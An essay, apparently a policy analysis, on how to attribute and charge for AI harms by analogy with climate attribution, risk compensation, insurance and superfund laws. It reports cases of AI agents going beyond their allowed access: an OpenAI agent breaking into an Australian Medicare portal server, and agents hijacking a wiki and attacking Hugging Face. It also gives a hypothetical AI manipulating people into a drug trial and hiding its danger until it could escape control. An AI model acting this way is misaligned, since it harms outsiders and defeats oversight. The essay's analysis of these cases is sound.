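Other studies agree more closely on how much climate change strengthened the storm's winds than on how much more likely it made such a storm. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change enhanced intensity of Hurricane Melissa* (2025) used the same model as Imperial and reports that climate change made such storms about five times as frequent. S&P Global estimates ten times, but its figure for the increase in wind speed, about 6%, is close to Imperial's. Rainfall was harder to attribute. World Weather Attribution found that heavy five-day rain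 in Jamaica had become about 30% more intense, but climate models could not reproduce the trend, so it claimed only an increase of more than 9%. It adds that global data and models represent the Caribbean's climate poorly. Countries with poor data may therefore have weaker evidence for their claims, even when a storm has hit them badly.

None of these studies divides Melissa's damage among companies. As a rough illustration, Chevron's 0.025°C is about 2% of global warming, and 2% of $0.9 billion is $18 million. A proper calculation would have to simulate the storm again without Chevron's emissions, because damage does not rise linearly with wind speed.

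### Why the method suits carbon

Fuel companies record how much fuel they sell, and the fuel's chemistry determines how much carbon dioxide it releases when burned. Heede did not have to trace a barrel of oil to a particular car, because nearly all oil is burned and the carbon dioxide spreads throughout the atmosphere.

The damages from different emitters can also be roughly added together. Callahan and Mankin found that each additional percentage point of emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion in heat losses. Investor-owned producers and state-owned producers each caused about $14 trillion of the $28 trillion total. The relationship is imperfect because damage also depends on when the emissions occurred. Between 1920 and 2020, Saudi Aramco's fuel released 17% more carbon dioxide than Chevron's but caused only about 4% more in heat losses. Even so, a court that knew only an emitter's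 share of the world's emissions could make a reasonable first estimate of the damage.

### Looking for AI's ton

**Training compute**, the amount of calculation used to train a model, looks like the closest equivalent to a ton of emissions. A regulator could estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But models trained with the same amount of compute can pose different levels of danger. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so a cheap model can soon match an expensive older one. A small model trained to write malicious software may also do more harm than a dozen large ones that translate documents.

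**Capability** is closer to what people fear, but test scores can't be added together. Two models that each score 40% on a hacking test are less dangerous than one that scores 80%, but they may be more dangerous if thousands of criminals use them. Hacking skill also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Nor does a capability score reflect safeguards, so it would not have shown that OpenAI's agent in the Medicare breach lacked the usual ones.

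**Usage** resembles burning fuel, since a model that nobody runs does no harm. But a billion requests for homework help may do less damage than one request for help with fraud. Counting customers' requests would also have missed the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was running it internally.

**Revenue** is the easiest of the four to audit, but it only measures what customers pay. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the people who misuse it.

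Suppose criminals use AI to steal $100 million from bank accounts in a year. Developer A sells a large model with good safeguards, and B sells a smaller one with weaker safeguards. C gives away a small model whose safeguards anyone can remove. The table shows what each would pay under different measures. It leaves out capability because there is no sensible way to turn test scores into shares.

| Basis for the bill | A | B | C |
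|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $75 million | $24 million | $1 million |
| Usage on the developer's own computers | $60 million | $40 million | nothing |
| Revenue | $70 million | $30 million | nothing |
| Thefts that used its model | $10 million | $20 million | $70 million |

A regulator could combine several measures of a developer's share of AI harm into an index, with extra weight for weak safeguards. Climate accounts also use weights. Heede counts a ton of methane as 21 tons of carbon dioxide, because physicists can calculate how much heat each gas traps over a century. Setting weights for AI would require knowing how much harm different models had done, which is what the index is supposed to estimate.

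Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, make the counting even harder. One person can download a model, alter it and pass it to a thousand others, who run it on their own machines, while the developer sees only one download. Oil companies also lose track of their product after selling it, but this hardly affects the estimate, since a gallon of gasoline does about the same damage whoever burns it.

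### A world without one developer

Even without a unit, researchers could try the leave-one-out method directly by estimating how much less harm there would be without one developer. This may be easy for a specific break-in, but for a trend they would first need to know how much harm would have happened without AI.

Suppose cyberattacks on hospitals rise from 20 a year to 50. AI would account for (50 − 20) ÷ 50, or 60%, of the attacks under the formula used for Melissa's likelihood, but only if nothing else had changed. Hospitals might have put more equipment online or become more willing to report attacks, and AI might have prevented other attacks by improving hospitals' defenses. Climate scientists can separate such influences because they have physical models of the atmosphere and decades of measurements. There is no comparable model of crime, and the tools that criminals use change every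 few months.

Another objection to removing a developer from the calculation is that a rival would have filled the gap. When Callahan and Mankin removed Chevron's emissions, they held the oil trade constant and did not ask whether Saudi Aramco would have sold more. Studies of AI could make the same assumption, but they would then estimate a developer's contribution to the harm that occurred, not how much safer the world would be without that developer.

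Pricing the damage is often the easiest step for AI harm. Banks know how much money is missing, and hospitals can count canceled operations. Lost trust in elections is harder to price, as is the loss of a trade that people spent years learning. Climate researchers have similar trouble pricing the loss of a homeland.

### The Medicare breach: a clear culprit and late evidence

OpenAI was the only AI developer that caused the Medicare breach, so its share among developers was 100% and no formula was needed to work it out. Information Age quotes the email in which OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The portal had a security flaw, but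 weak security does not usually reduce what an intruder owes.

The difficulty was getting the evidence. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed Services Australia nearly three months after the breach occurred. The agency's security team first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and needed four more days to confirm the flaw. The agency could examine its own server, but Australia depended largely on the company responsible to explain what the agent had been trying to do and to provide assurance that it had probably not seen any patient's records.

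A company may also fail to disclose an incident. Another swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. If an oil producer hid some of its output, the reported total would fall short of independent estimates of the world's emissions. Nobody has an independent total for AI incidents, so an unreported incident can't be detected in this way.

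### The PHP flaws: many contributors

PHP is a free programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could have let attackers run their own code on those sites. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that researchers at the security company Calif found them in August through an OpenAI program that lets open-source projects use its restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI, the security company Wiz and another organization verified the flaws. Everyone involved tried to keep them secret until the fixes were ready, because AI can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack very quickly.

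News under a PHP security embargo got out early. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo. A forum user also admitted accidentally revealing the news, unaware of any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

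PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how they argued over fixes that might break other software, while nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a site. The work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called this "a structural failure" and now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

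Suppose a thief used one of the flaws to steal an online shop's customer data the day after the leak. The leave-one-out method gives strange results:

- Without the thief, the data would have been safe.
- Without the leak, the shop might have installed the fix in time.
- Without the two-year delay, the flaw might not have existed.
- Without OpenAI's model, the flaw might have stayed open until a criminal found it.

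If removing any one of the first three would have prevented the theft, each of them caused 100% of it, and the shares add up to 300%. Dividing the bill equally would charge a careless forum user as much as the thief. OpenAI's contribution might be negative, since *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. By contrast, every ton of carbon dioxide adds to the warming. If the thief had used a different company's model to write the attack, that developer would belong on the list too, but the shop would probably never find out.

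Pricing the harm is no easier. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. If it had, some of the cost came from the overreaction rather than the flaws.

### The records a claimant would need

Heede could count fossil fuel companies' emissions because the companies had reported their production to investors and regulators long before anyone sought to charge them for the emissions. AI developers would have to start keeping comparable records for this purpose.

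Incident reports should go to both the victim and the regulator within days, and describe what the system did, which safeguards it had, and when the developer noticed. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face contains some of this information, including the admission, quoted in Fortune (2026), that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Such an admission would be very useful to a claimant, so companies might leave it out unless the law requires it.

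Public incident databases are a poor substitute. For example, *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of a news article about a fault that caused only inconvenience. Such entries reflect press coverage and cannot prove who broke into a server.

**Agent logs** should record each action, its time, the model version and the person or company that assigned the task. Agents could also carry an identifier visible to outside servers, so that victims could match their own records with the developer's. Since developers could delete or alter logs, an independent body should hold a copy, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Courts could presume that a developer was responsible if it had failed to keep the required logs. Logging also puts privacy at risk, because a log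 of everything an agent does may contain the user's emails, bank details and medical questions. A short retention period would protect users better, but logs might be deleted before a slow investigation could use them. Even OpenAI needed almost two months to find the Medicare breach in its own records.

A model's **provenance** is a record of the model it was built from, who changed it and what they changed. If a faulty medical chatbot is an altered version of an American company's free model, this record would help a court decide whether the fault was in the original or the alteration. It would also settle who is responsible for a model after one developer buys another. Provenance works well for businesses that want to sell to hospitals and banks, but someone who steals a copy of a model has no reason to keep a record.

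These records would make it practical to attribute many individual incidents, but they would not produce a single number for a developer's share of all AI harm.

### Market shares in place of proof

Under market-share liability, a court can sometimes divide damages among manufacturers by their share of sales when victims cannot tell whose product hurt them. The Supreme Court of California adopted this approach in 1980 for DES, a drug that many companies had made to the same formula. Doctors had given it to pregnant women, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later, when it was often impossible to identify which company had made the pills. Callahan and Mankin note that some jurisdictions have limited market-share liability, and that courts may prefer to keep their traditional tests of causation.

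DES pills were interchangeable, so a company with 20% of sales had probably caused about 20% of the harm. AI models are rarely interchangeable. In the earlier example of the $100 million theft, dividing liability by market share would make the most careful developer pay most of the damages. This method would be unnecessary for the Medicare breach, where the culprit is known, and misleading for PHP, where the main contributors were not selling the same thing.

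Dividing compensation by market share could work for narrow products with similar risks. Suppose four services clone voices equally well, have equally weak safeguards, and sell 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of all cloned speech. Criminals use one of them to imitate people's voices and trick their relatives out of $30 million. The victims have recordings but cannot tell which service made them, so the largest service would pay $15 million and the smallest $1.5 million.

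A service should be able to avoid liability by proving that it was not involved, as makers of DES could. If the largest one had put a hidden mark in all its recordings, and none of the victims' recordings contained it, the other three would have to pay the $30 million in proportion to their sales: $18 million, $9 million and $3 million. They would then have a strong reason to mark their own recordings. Market-share liability is justified by a lack of evidence about which company caused the harm, so rewarding companies for creating that evidence would gradually make it unnecessary to divide liability by market share.

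A measure based on sales would miss voice-cloning models that people download for free and run at home. For harm from these models, and for slow effects such as lost jobs, lawmakers would have to decide any split of the compensation costs, which they can do without claiming to have measured anyone's contribution.

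## Can compensation be owed for a risk before harm occurs?

Loss-and-damage money is for harm that has already happened, but the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. If they did, there might be no company left to pay and perhaps nobody left to compensate. Any compensation for those dangers would therefore have to come beforehand, though paying for a danger does not make it acceptable. The best argument for paying before harm occurs is that developers could pay for only a small part of a large disaster afterwards. This argument holds whether or not exposure to a risk is itself a harm, which philosophers dispute.

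### Is a near miss a harm?

*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe 2021) describes a case in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but it is less clear that she harms him or owes him anything.

If Beth exposes Adam to a risk but does him no damage, she owes him nothing under negligence law. Adar and Perry (2023) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that a claimant must prove actual damage, and that exposure to a risk is not enough even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. They think the law should change. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not the co-author of that article) accepts that imposing a risk might be a wrong but denies that it can be a harm. On his view, the state may fine Beth or take away her license, but Adam has lost nothing for which she could compensate him. Stephen Perry and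 Arthur Ripstein have also argued that making people liable for the risks they impose is incompatible with central features of negligence law. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends David McCarthy's theory of such liability against their objections.

Other philosophers think that exposure to a risk can be a harm. John Oberdiek argues that it can reduce a person's autonomy, which requires having acceptable options to choose from. If a bullet just misses your head, you are unhurt, but a step to the left would have killed you. For that moment you were less free to move safely, even if you never noticed the bullet. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, Oberdiek's argument cannot rest on the victim's distress, because if risking is wrong, it is wrong whether or not it has consequences.

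In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) objects that it is odd to explain what is wrong with attempted murder by saying that the target could no longer step safely to the left. Shooting at a person in a coma is still wrong, even though she has no freedom of movement to lose. Placani thinks the shooter harms his target's dignity by treating her as less than a moral equal.

Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, argues that a risk can be a harm even if it never leads to injury and the person never learns about it. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that risk is harmful in few cases, if any, so its moral importance must come from something else. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, argues that unwanted risks can harm people but calls this an unpopular position.

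Placani's argument offers limited support for compensating people endangered by AI, because she applies it only to people who impose a risk in order to cause harm. AI developers are not trying to cause a catastrophe. She thinks reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but does not say which ones do. Oberdiek's argument fits AI better, since nobody can step out of the way of a global catastrophe. But it does not establish how much the lost freedom is worth. Driving also exposes other people to risk, so if every exposure called for compensation, we would all constantly owe each other small sums.

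### Nozick's broken arm

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks why we don't let people do anything to others if they pay full compensation. His main answer is that people would fear some harms even if they knew they would be compensated. If you hear that someone may take your car next month and will fully compensate you, you will not spend the month in dread. If you hear that he may break your arm, you probably will, even if he promises to pay $500 more than full compensation. Other people will also be afraid, and those he never injures will get nothing for their fear. Nozick adds that some injuries are beyond compensation, and that the person who causes them may be unable to pay.

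He does not want to ban every act that might hurt someone who has not agreed to it, because that would make life insecure and sacrifice great benefits. If people do not fear an act, and getting their consent beforehand is impossible or very costly, for instance because nobody knows who the victim will be, it may be permissible to act first and compensate the victim afterwards. This exception does not apply when the victim simply refuses consent.

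By this standard, a developer could perhaps risk a minor software failure and pay for any damage afterward, but it could not risk a global catastrophe, because people fear such an event, no company could afford the compensation, and many victims would not be alive to receive it.

Risks that are tiny for each person are more difficult. Nozick considers a rule that an act violates your rights once its expected harm to you (probability times severity) reaches a threshold. An expected loss of $1 billion a year, spread evenly over 8 billion people, is about 12 cents each, which is probably below any threshold high enough to allow railways. But many developers could each stay below the threshold while together creating a serious danger.

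Somebody then has to decide which risks are worth taking. Nozick points out that mining and trains may endanger a passerby as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, yet we allow only the first two, because they are valuable enough. He admits that without a central authority, nobody has the right to make this decision for everyone. Governments are in a similar position with AI, since no world authority can decide whether a training run is valuable enough to justify its risk.

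The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that Nozick would stop people from enforcing their own rights where this endangers others, but would have them compensated for the ban. An AI developer might ask for the same if a government stopped its training run. However, the people in Nozick's example lose a way of protecting themselves, which is a better reason for compensation than lost profit.

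### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make the best-known case for compensating people for AI risk. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company creates a superintelligence, she will share the risk, although she took no part in the project and did not consent to it. Fairness therefore requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. The same applies to everyone the project endangers, which includes at least every human alive at the time.

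Under the proposed Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider compensating people for the probable harm they bear from other people's activities. This matters most when full compensation afterwards is impossible, for example because the victim would be dead or whoever caused the harm could not afford to pay.

The argument requires only that it is unfair for a few people to take most of the gains from a gamble that endangers everyone, so it doesn't depend on exposure to risk being a harm. But it is addressed to people who already care about fairness, and it doesn't determine how large a commensurate share would be.

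The timing of the girl's share also matters. If she is paid only when things turn out well, she gets nothing in the futures where she needs help most. This is unavoidable for human extinction, because no one would be left to spend the money. But a smaller disaster could ruin both her village and the company that had promised to pay, or she could die of something else before AI makes anyone rich. Paying her while the danger lasts would avoid both problems.

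Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging for risks can discourage useful work. Suppose an AI system for designing medicines brings the world $10 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected harm, while its developer earns $2 billion. If the developer has to pay the $3 billion and gets no credit for benefits to others, it will shut the system down, and the world will lose a net $7 billion. Governments could avoid this by rewarding those benefits separately, as they do when they subsidize research.

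Some reasons for sharing AI's gains have nothing to do with danger. Since nobody knows who will create superintelligence, most people would be better off agreeing in advance to share the proceeds, as a form of insurance. If AI made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output would be enough to give everyone $40,000 a year.

### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company would bind itself in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever became extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, illustrate it with rates that rise like income tax:

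| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that made $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would donate about $488 billion. Even Nvidia's $73 billion profit would have fallen short of the first threshold, which was already about $81 billion at 2017 world output.

The Windfall Clause would benefit the girl in Azerbaijan, but the danger to her is hardly part of the case for it. Its four main aims are to support people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, smooth the transition to advanced AI, and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. O'Keefe and colleagues bring up risk when they answer the worry that the clause would discourage innovation. Citing Bostrom and colleagues, they hope it would make companies bear some of the public harm from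 innovation and compensate those who suffer it. In the conclusion of a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) note that humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way".

The clause would work badly as compensation for risk. A company could endanger everyone for ten years, never make a windfall, and owe nothing. A careful company and a reckless one with the same profits would donate the same amount. The clause has practical advantages over a tax, since a company can sign it without waiting for legislation, and the money can go abroad. But companies have less reason to sign as enormous profits become more likely, and O'Keefe and colleagues already considered the project urgent in 2020.

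### A danger that costs $1 billion a year

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is:

*1% × $100 billion = $1 billion a year*

If the developer can pay at most $20 billion, liability after harm makes it face only:

*1% × $20 billion = $0.2 billion a year*

The other $0.8 billion, or 80% of the expected loss, costs the developer nothing. Suppose a better safety team would cost $300 million a year and halve the chance of disaster. It would reduce the expected loss by $500 million a year but save the developer only $100 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not hire the team.

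The gap widens for larger disasters. A 0.1% yearly chance of $10 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The same developer faces $20 million of that, or 0.2%. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it could get.

Stephen Perry argues that exposure to risk is not itself a harm. Even on his view, if victims are entitled to compensation after a disaster, someone has to make sure beforehand that the money will be there.

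### Closing the gap

A government could charge the developer each year for the risk, before any harm occurs. The fee should be $800 million rather than $1 billion, because the developer already faces $200 million in expected liability. If the new safety team halved the risk, the fee would fall to $400 million and the expected liability to $100 million. The developer would then save $500 million by spending $300 million on the team.

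In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee of this kind for each large training run, priced using a survey of experts. Any error in the experts' estimate would carry over to the fee. If the true chance of harm is 1% but the experts say 0.1%, the fee will be a tenth of what it should be.

Charging for a risk also does not by itself compensate anyone. Trout would spend the money on public-interest AI programs, especially safety research, which might protect people better than cash. If a government instead divided $0.8 billion a year equally among 8 billion people, each would get 10 cents, which would probably cost more than that to deliver. Paying countries would make more sense. A country of 20 million people would get $2 million a year, enough to improve the security of some hospital computers.

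A government could instead require the developer to carry $100 billion of insurance. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $1 billion a year, and could charge less for better safety. The insurer would pay people who had actually suffered damage. Requiring only $20 billion of insurance would change little, since the developer can already pay that much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that a narrow but deep insurance requirement would suit the most advanced AI better than a broad and shallow one.

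Insurers may be unable to estimate the risk or unwilling to cover so much of it, and no policy could pay out after human extinction. A government could guarantee the largest losses, but Tran warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public covering the losses while companies keep the profits.

Weil would have courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, fails to recruit enough people honestly, and manipulates others into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries. Punitive damages would be added for the larger risk, because a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

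If there were ten near misses for every disaster in the $100 billion example, a near miss would happen about every ten years. Punitive damages of $8 billion each time would cover the missing $0.8 billion a year. With only two near misses per disaster, courts would have to award $40 billion each time, twice what the developer can pay. Weil accepts that his method has this limit. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, it could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten it probably would not deter the most extreme risks.

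Trout doubts that the method would work. Such damages would be new in law and might be unconstitutional in the United States. Smaller harms that reliably indicate larger risks may be hard to find, and courts' estimates would vary widely. Developers might decide that hiring good lawyers is a safer investment than improving safety, and they would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, with far less than $8 billion at stake.

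The table compares the remedies for the $100 billion example, leaving out ordinary damages for the near misses themselves.

| Remedy | Developer's expected cost per year | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | $0.2 billion | disaster victims |
| Yearly fee plus liability | $1 billion | people at risk or safety programs, then disaster victims |
| $100 billion of insurance | $1 billion | disaster victims, through the insurer |
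| Punitive damages, ten near misses per disaster | $1 billion | mostly victims of near misses |
| Punitive damages, two near misses per disaster | $0.6 billion | mostly victims of near misses |

Insurance is better than a fee or punitive damages for disasters that insurers can cover, because it pays the people who suffer the damage. A fee is better for disasters too large to insure. Punitive damages depend on luck, but they could correct a fee that was too low, since a near miss shows that the system was more dangerous than the experts thought.

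### Does payment license the danger?

A 1% yearly chance of disaster adds up to almost 10% over a decade. Many people would say that governments should prevent such a risk rather than charge developers for it. A developer that pays $1 billion a year may feel it has bought the right to continue, and a government that spends the money may be reluctant to stop the developer.

Whether payment gives permission depends on whether it is a price or a fine. A driver who puts $50 in a parking meter has done nothing wrong and may come back tomorrow, but one who pays a $50 fine for blocking a fire station has still done something wrong. If he does it every day, the authorities should take away his license, even if he always pays promptly. Prices suit activities that should continue as long as they are worth more than they cost. Weil treats much of AI this way. If a system's benefits exceed its expected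 liability, its developer and customers should be willing to go ahead, and if the benefits don't exceed it, society should want caution.

But a price works only if it covers the whole harm, and nobody knows what human extinction would cost or how likely AI is to cause it. The 1% in the example is made up. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which supports regulating catastrophic risks even when nobody can estimate their probability.

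The objection is right that no payment should authorize a risk that is too great to take, but payment can still be useful alongside prohibitions. Governments can ban the release of untested models, fine companies that break the ban, and charge companies for the risk that remains even when they follow every rule. Similarly, a blasting company needs a permit and must still pay for any windows it breaks.

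Contributions that do not depend on conduct may buy goodwill without giving anyone a reason to take care. Suppose a developer gives $100 million a year to a fund for AI victims, choosing the amount itself, as governments do with the loss-and-damage Fund. It will give the same amount whether or not it hires the $300 million safety team, so the donation gives it no additional reason to hire the team. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize a related danger, that signing the Windfall Clause might make companies feel freer to behave badly elsewhere, but they still think the clause is worth pursuing.

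Making payments compulsory does not necessarily make operators more careful. The American government charged nuclear plant operators an indemnity fee equal to a fixed rate times each plant's maximum power. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to take more care, except in choosing how powerful a plant to build. An AI fee based only on the size of a training run would have the same flaw.

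### Can a poor country agree to be endangered?

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful risk acceptable, which is why a boxer cannot complain about being punched. Placani notes that the consent must be free and informed. If AI developers offered a poor country $50 million a year to accept the risk from their next models, the country's consent would have to meet both conditions.

The country's government would know much less about the models than the developers do, and even the developers disagree about the danger. It might also need the money badly enough to accept almost any offer. Jones reports that by 2018 developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their revenue on debt repayments, and some were spending as much as 70%.

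Poor countries can make valid agreements. They borrow money and sign trade deals, and it would be patronizing to tell them they may not decide for themselves. But their poverty affects the price they get. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave someone glad that something happened, from market compensation, which is what the person would have negotiated beforehand. A government desperate for cash will negotiate badly, so AI developers could pay less for endangering a child in Malawi than for endangering one in Norway. Paying the same amount per person everywhere would prevent this.

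It is also doubtful that a government can consent for everyone. A minister's signature on a contract does not mean that the girl in Azerbaijan has agreed to anything. Governments do accept some dangers for their citizens, for example when they license a nuclear plant, but their claim to do so is weaker if citizens cannot vote them out.

The biggest obstacle to paying countries for their consent is that a global catastrophe would not spare those that refused. If 150 governments accepted the money and Vanuatu did not, Vanuatu would face the same danger. If each country had a veto, a single government could stop AI development everywhere or demand a fortune for its signature. But if the developers went ahead anyway, they could hardly claim to have Vanuatu's consent. Nozick's exception for cases where it is too difficult to ask would not help them, because Vanuatu would have been asked and would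 have refused.

Consent is more realistic for limited risks than for global ones. A country might let a developer test a medical chatbot in its hospitals in return for money, provided that the country saw all the results and could end the trial at any time, and that patients kept their right to compensation. For a global risk, payment makes more sense as partial redress than as the price of permission. A government could accept the money while declaring that it does not consent to the risk and keeping its right to claim for any damage. Vulnerable countries already do something similar when they accept money from the loss-and-damage Fund without giving up their claims against high emitters.

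## What schemes have been proposed to make AI developers pay?

Apart from ordinary lawsuits, nothing yet makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems do to outsiders. Scholars have suggested a levy on developers, an international compensation pool, and bonds whose investors lose their money if an AI system does serious damage. The UN also wants a global AI fund, but it would pay for computing power and skills rather than compensation for harm. The closest climate precedent is a pair of American state laws that bill fossil fuel companies for past emissions, and federal judges blocked one of these laws twice in 2026.

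### Bills for oil companies

In 2024 Vermont became the first American state to pass a climate "superfund" law, which a flood in July 2023 helped prompt. The name comes from a 1980 federal law that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste, even if they broke no rule when they dumped it. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) explains that Vermont's law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas. Each is strictly liable for a share of the state's climate costs in proportion to its emissions. Vermont plans to spend the money on repairing climate damage and preparing for more.

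Vermont must calculate what climate change has cost it before it can bill any company. Frazier reported that officials hoped to know the total and each company's share by mid-January 2025. In its August 2026 statement *New York Judge Blocks State of New York's Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026), the US Justice Department still described the amount as unspecified.

New York avoided this delay by choosing the total first. Under its law, signed in December 2024, large producers would together pay $3 billion a year for 25 years, or $75 billion in all. That is about 90 times what governments have pledged to the loss-and-damage Fund. *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026) reports that the law covers emissions anywhere in the world from 2000 to 2024 and applies only to companies above a threshold of a billion tons. If those companies had emitted 300 billion tons between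 them, one that had emitted 6 billion tons would owe 2% of the total, or $60 million a year.

Both states are applying historical responsibility to companies instead of countries. New York's start date also avoids the objection that early emitters could not have known about the danger. But the money would stay in New York, a rich state whose residents have burned a lot of fuel themselves, and none would go to places like a flooded village in Pakistan.

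### The courts block New York

Twenty-two Republican state attorneys general and several industry groups sued New York over its climate superfund law in February 2025, and Judge Brenda Sannes ruled in their favor on August 31, 2026. According to *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026), Sannes held that billing companies for emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, which the federal Clean Air Act leaves to the national government. She also held that the law intruded on foreign affairs because climate change is a global problem. She relied on a 2021 appeals court decision against New York City, which had sued oil companies for damages, and saw "very little daylight" between that lawsuit and the state's law.

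A second federal judge blocked New York's climate superfund law on September 23, Law360 reported in *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*. New York is appealing both rulings. The federal government has also sued Vermont, and that case was still open when the Justice Department described it on August 31. Vermont's position looks weak because the appeals court that ruled against New York City in 2021 also covers Vermont.

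The Supreme Court may settle the matter for every state. On October 5 it heard a case over whether Boulder County, Colorado, can sue fossil fuel companies under state law, and the justices appeared split, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* (Winters, 2026) reports that a decision may not come until spring 2027 and could end all such state efforts. Lawmakers in five other states told Winters that the New York rulings had limited relevance for them, and most were still interested in passing their own laws.

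The judges in the New York rulings objected to a state, rather than the national government, charging companies. Neither of their grounds was that it is unfair to charge companies without proof of fault, or that nobody can measure their shares. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Clean Air Act for AI, so a state that billed AI developers would face a weaker version of the main objection. The foreign affairs objection would remain if it billed Chinese companies. If the state left them out to satisfy the courts, American developers could fairly complain that they were paying for their rivals' share of the damage.

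### Frazier's AI superfund

Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, proposed in October 2024 that states adapt Vermont's law to AI. AI developers would pay part of the public cost of recovering from cyberattacks their models helped cause, and large companies that adopt AI would help pay for support and retraining for people who lose their jobs to it.

Frazier chose these payers because they can reduce the harm. A developer can hold back a model that is likely to help attackers, and an employer can introduce AI gradually. If they go ahead quickly despite the known risks, he thinks they should share the cost. He mainly targets companies that rush to adopt AI without investing in the social safety net, and would not punish those that adopt it slowly. His scheme therefore depends partly on fault, unlike the climate laws, under which an oil company owes the same for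 each ton however responsibly it behaved.

Frazier compares AI developers to carmakers, which are liable for defective cars but not for accidents that are purely the driver's fault. He argues that a developer should not release a model if it cannot make the model resist misuse. This is one answer to developers who might object that only the people who misuse their models should pay. But misuse alone does not show that a product is defective. A bank robber can escape in a sound car, and a model may help an attacker by doing exactly what it does for an honest security tester. Before a state could bill a developer on this basis, someone would have to decide how much resistance to misuse a sound model should have.

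The state would also have to divide the cost among developers. Suppose it spends $40 million in a year on recovering from cyberattacks. It must first estimate how much of that is due to AI, and Frazier admits it is a "big assumption" that anyone could trace a meaningful fraction. If the state attributes a quarter to AI, developers owe $10 million between them. Frazier thinks dividing this sum may be easier than people expect, because only a few companies make the leading models. At the time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (large models that others adapt for many uses), and some of their products had more than 100 million monthly users.

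But having few payers does not determine how much each owes. User numbers, like computing power or revenue, do not show whose model the attackers used. Frazier concedes that both the climate and the AI versions work only if a state can assign the costs fairly and accurately, which he calls "a big if".

Job losses are harder still to attribute. Frazier expects economists to be able to identify the causes of unemployment with some precision. But suppose one accounting firm adopts AI, keeps all its staff and cuts its prices. A competitor that uses no AI loses its customers and lays off 500 people. A levy based on layoffs would charge the competitor, even though it lost business because of the other firm's AI. To charge the right firm, the state would have to work out which customers moved because of AI, and then decide whether a company should pay for cutting its prices.

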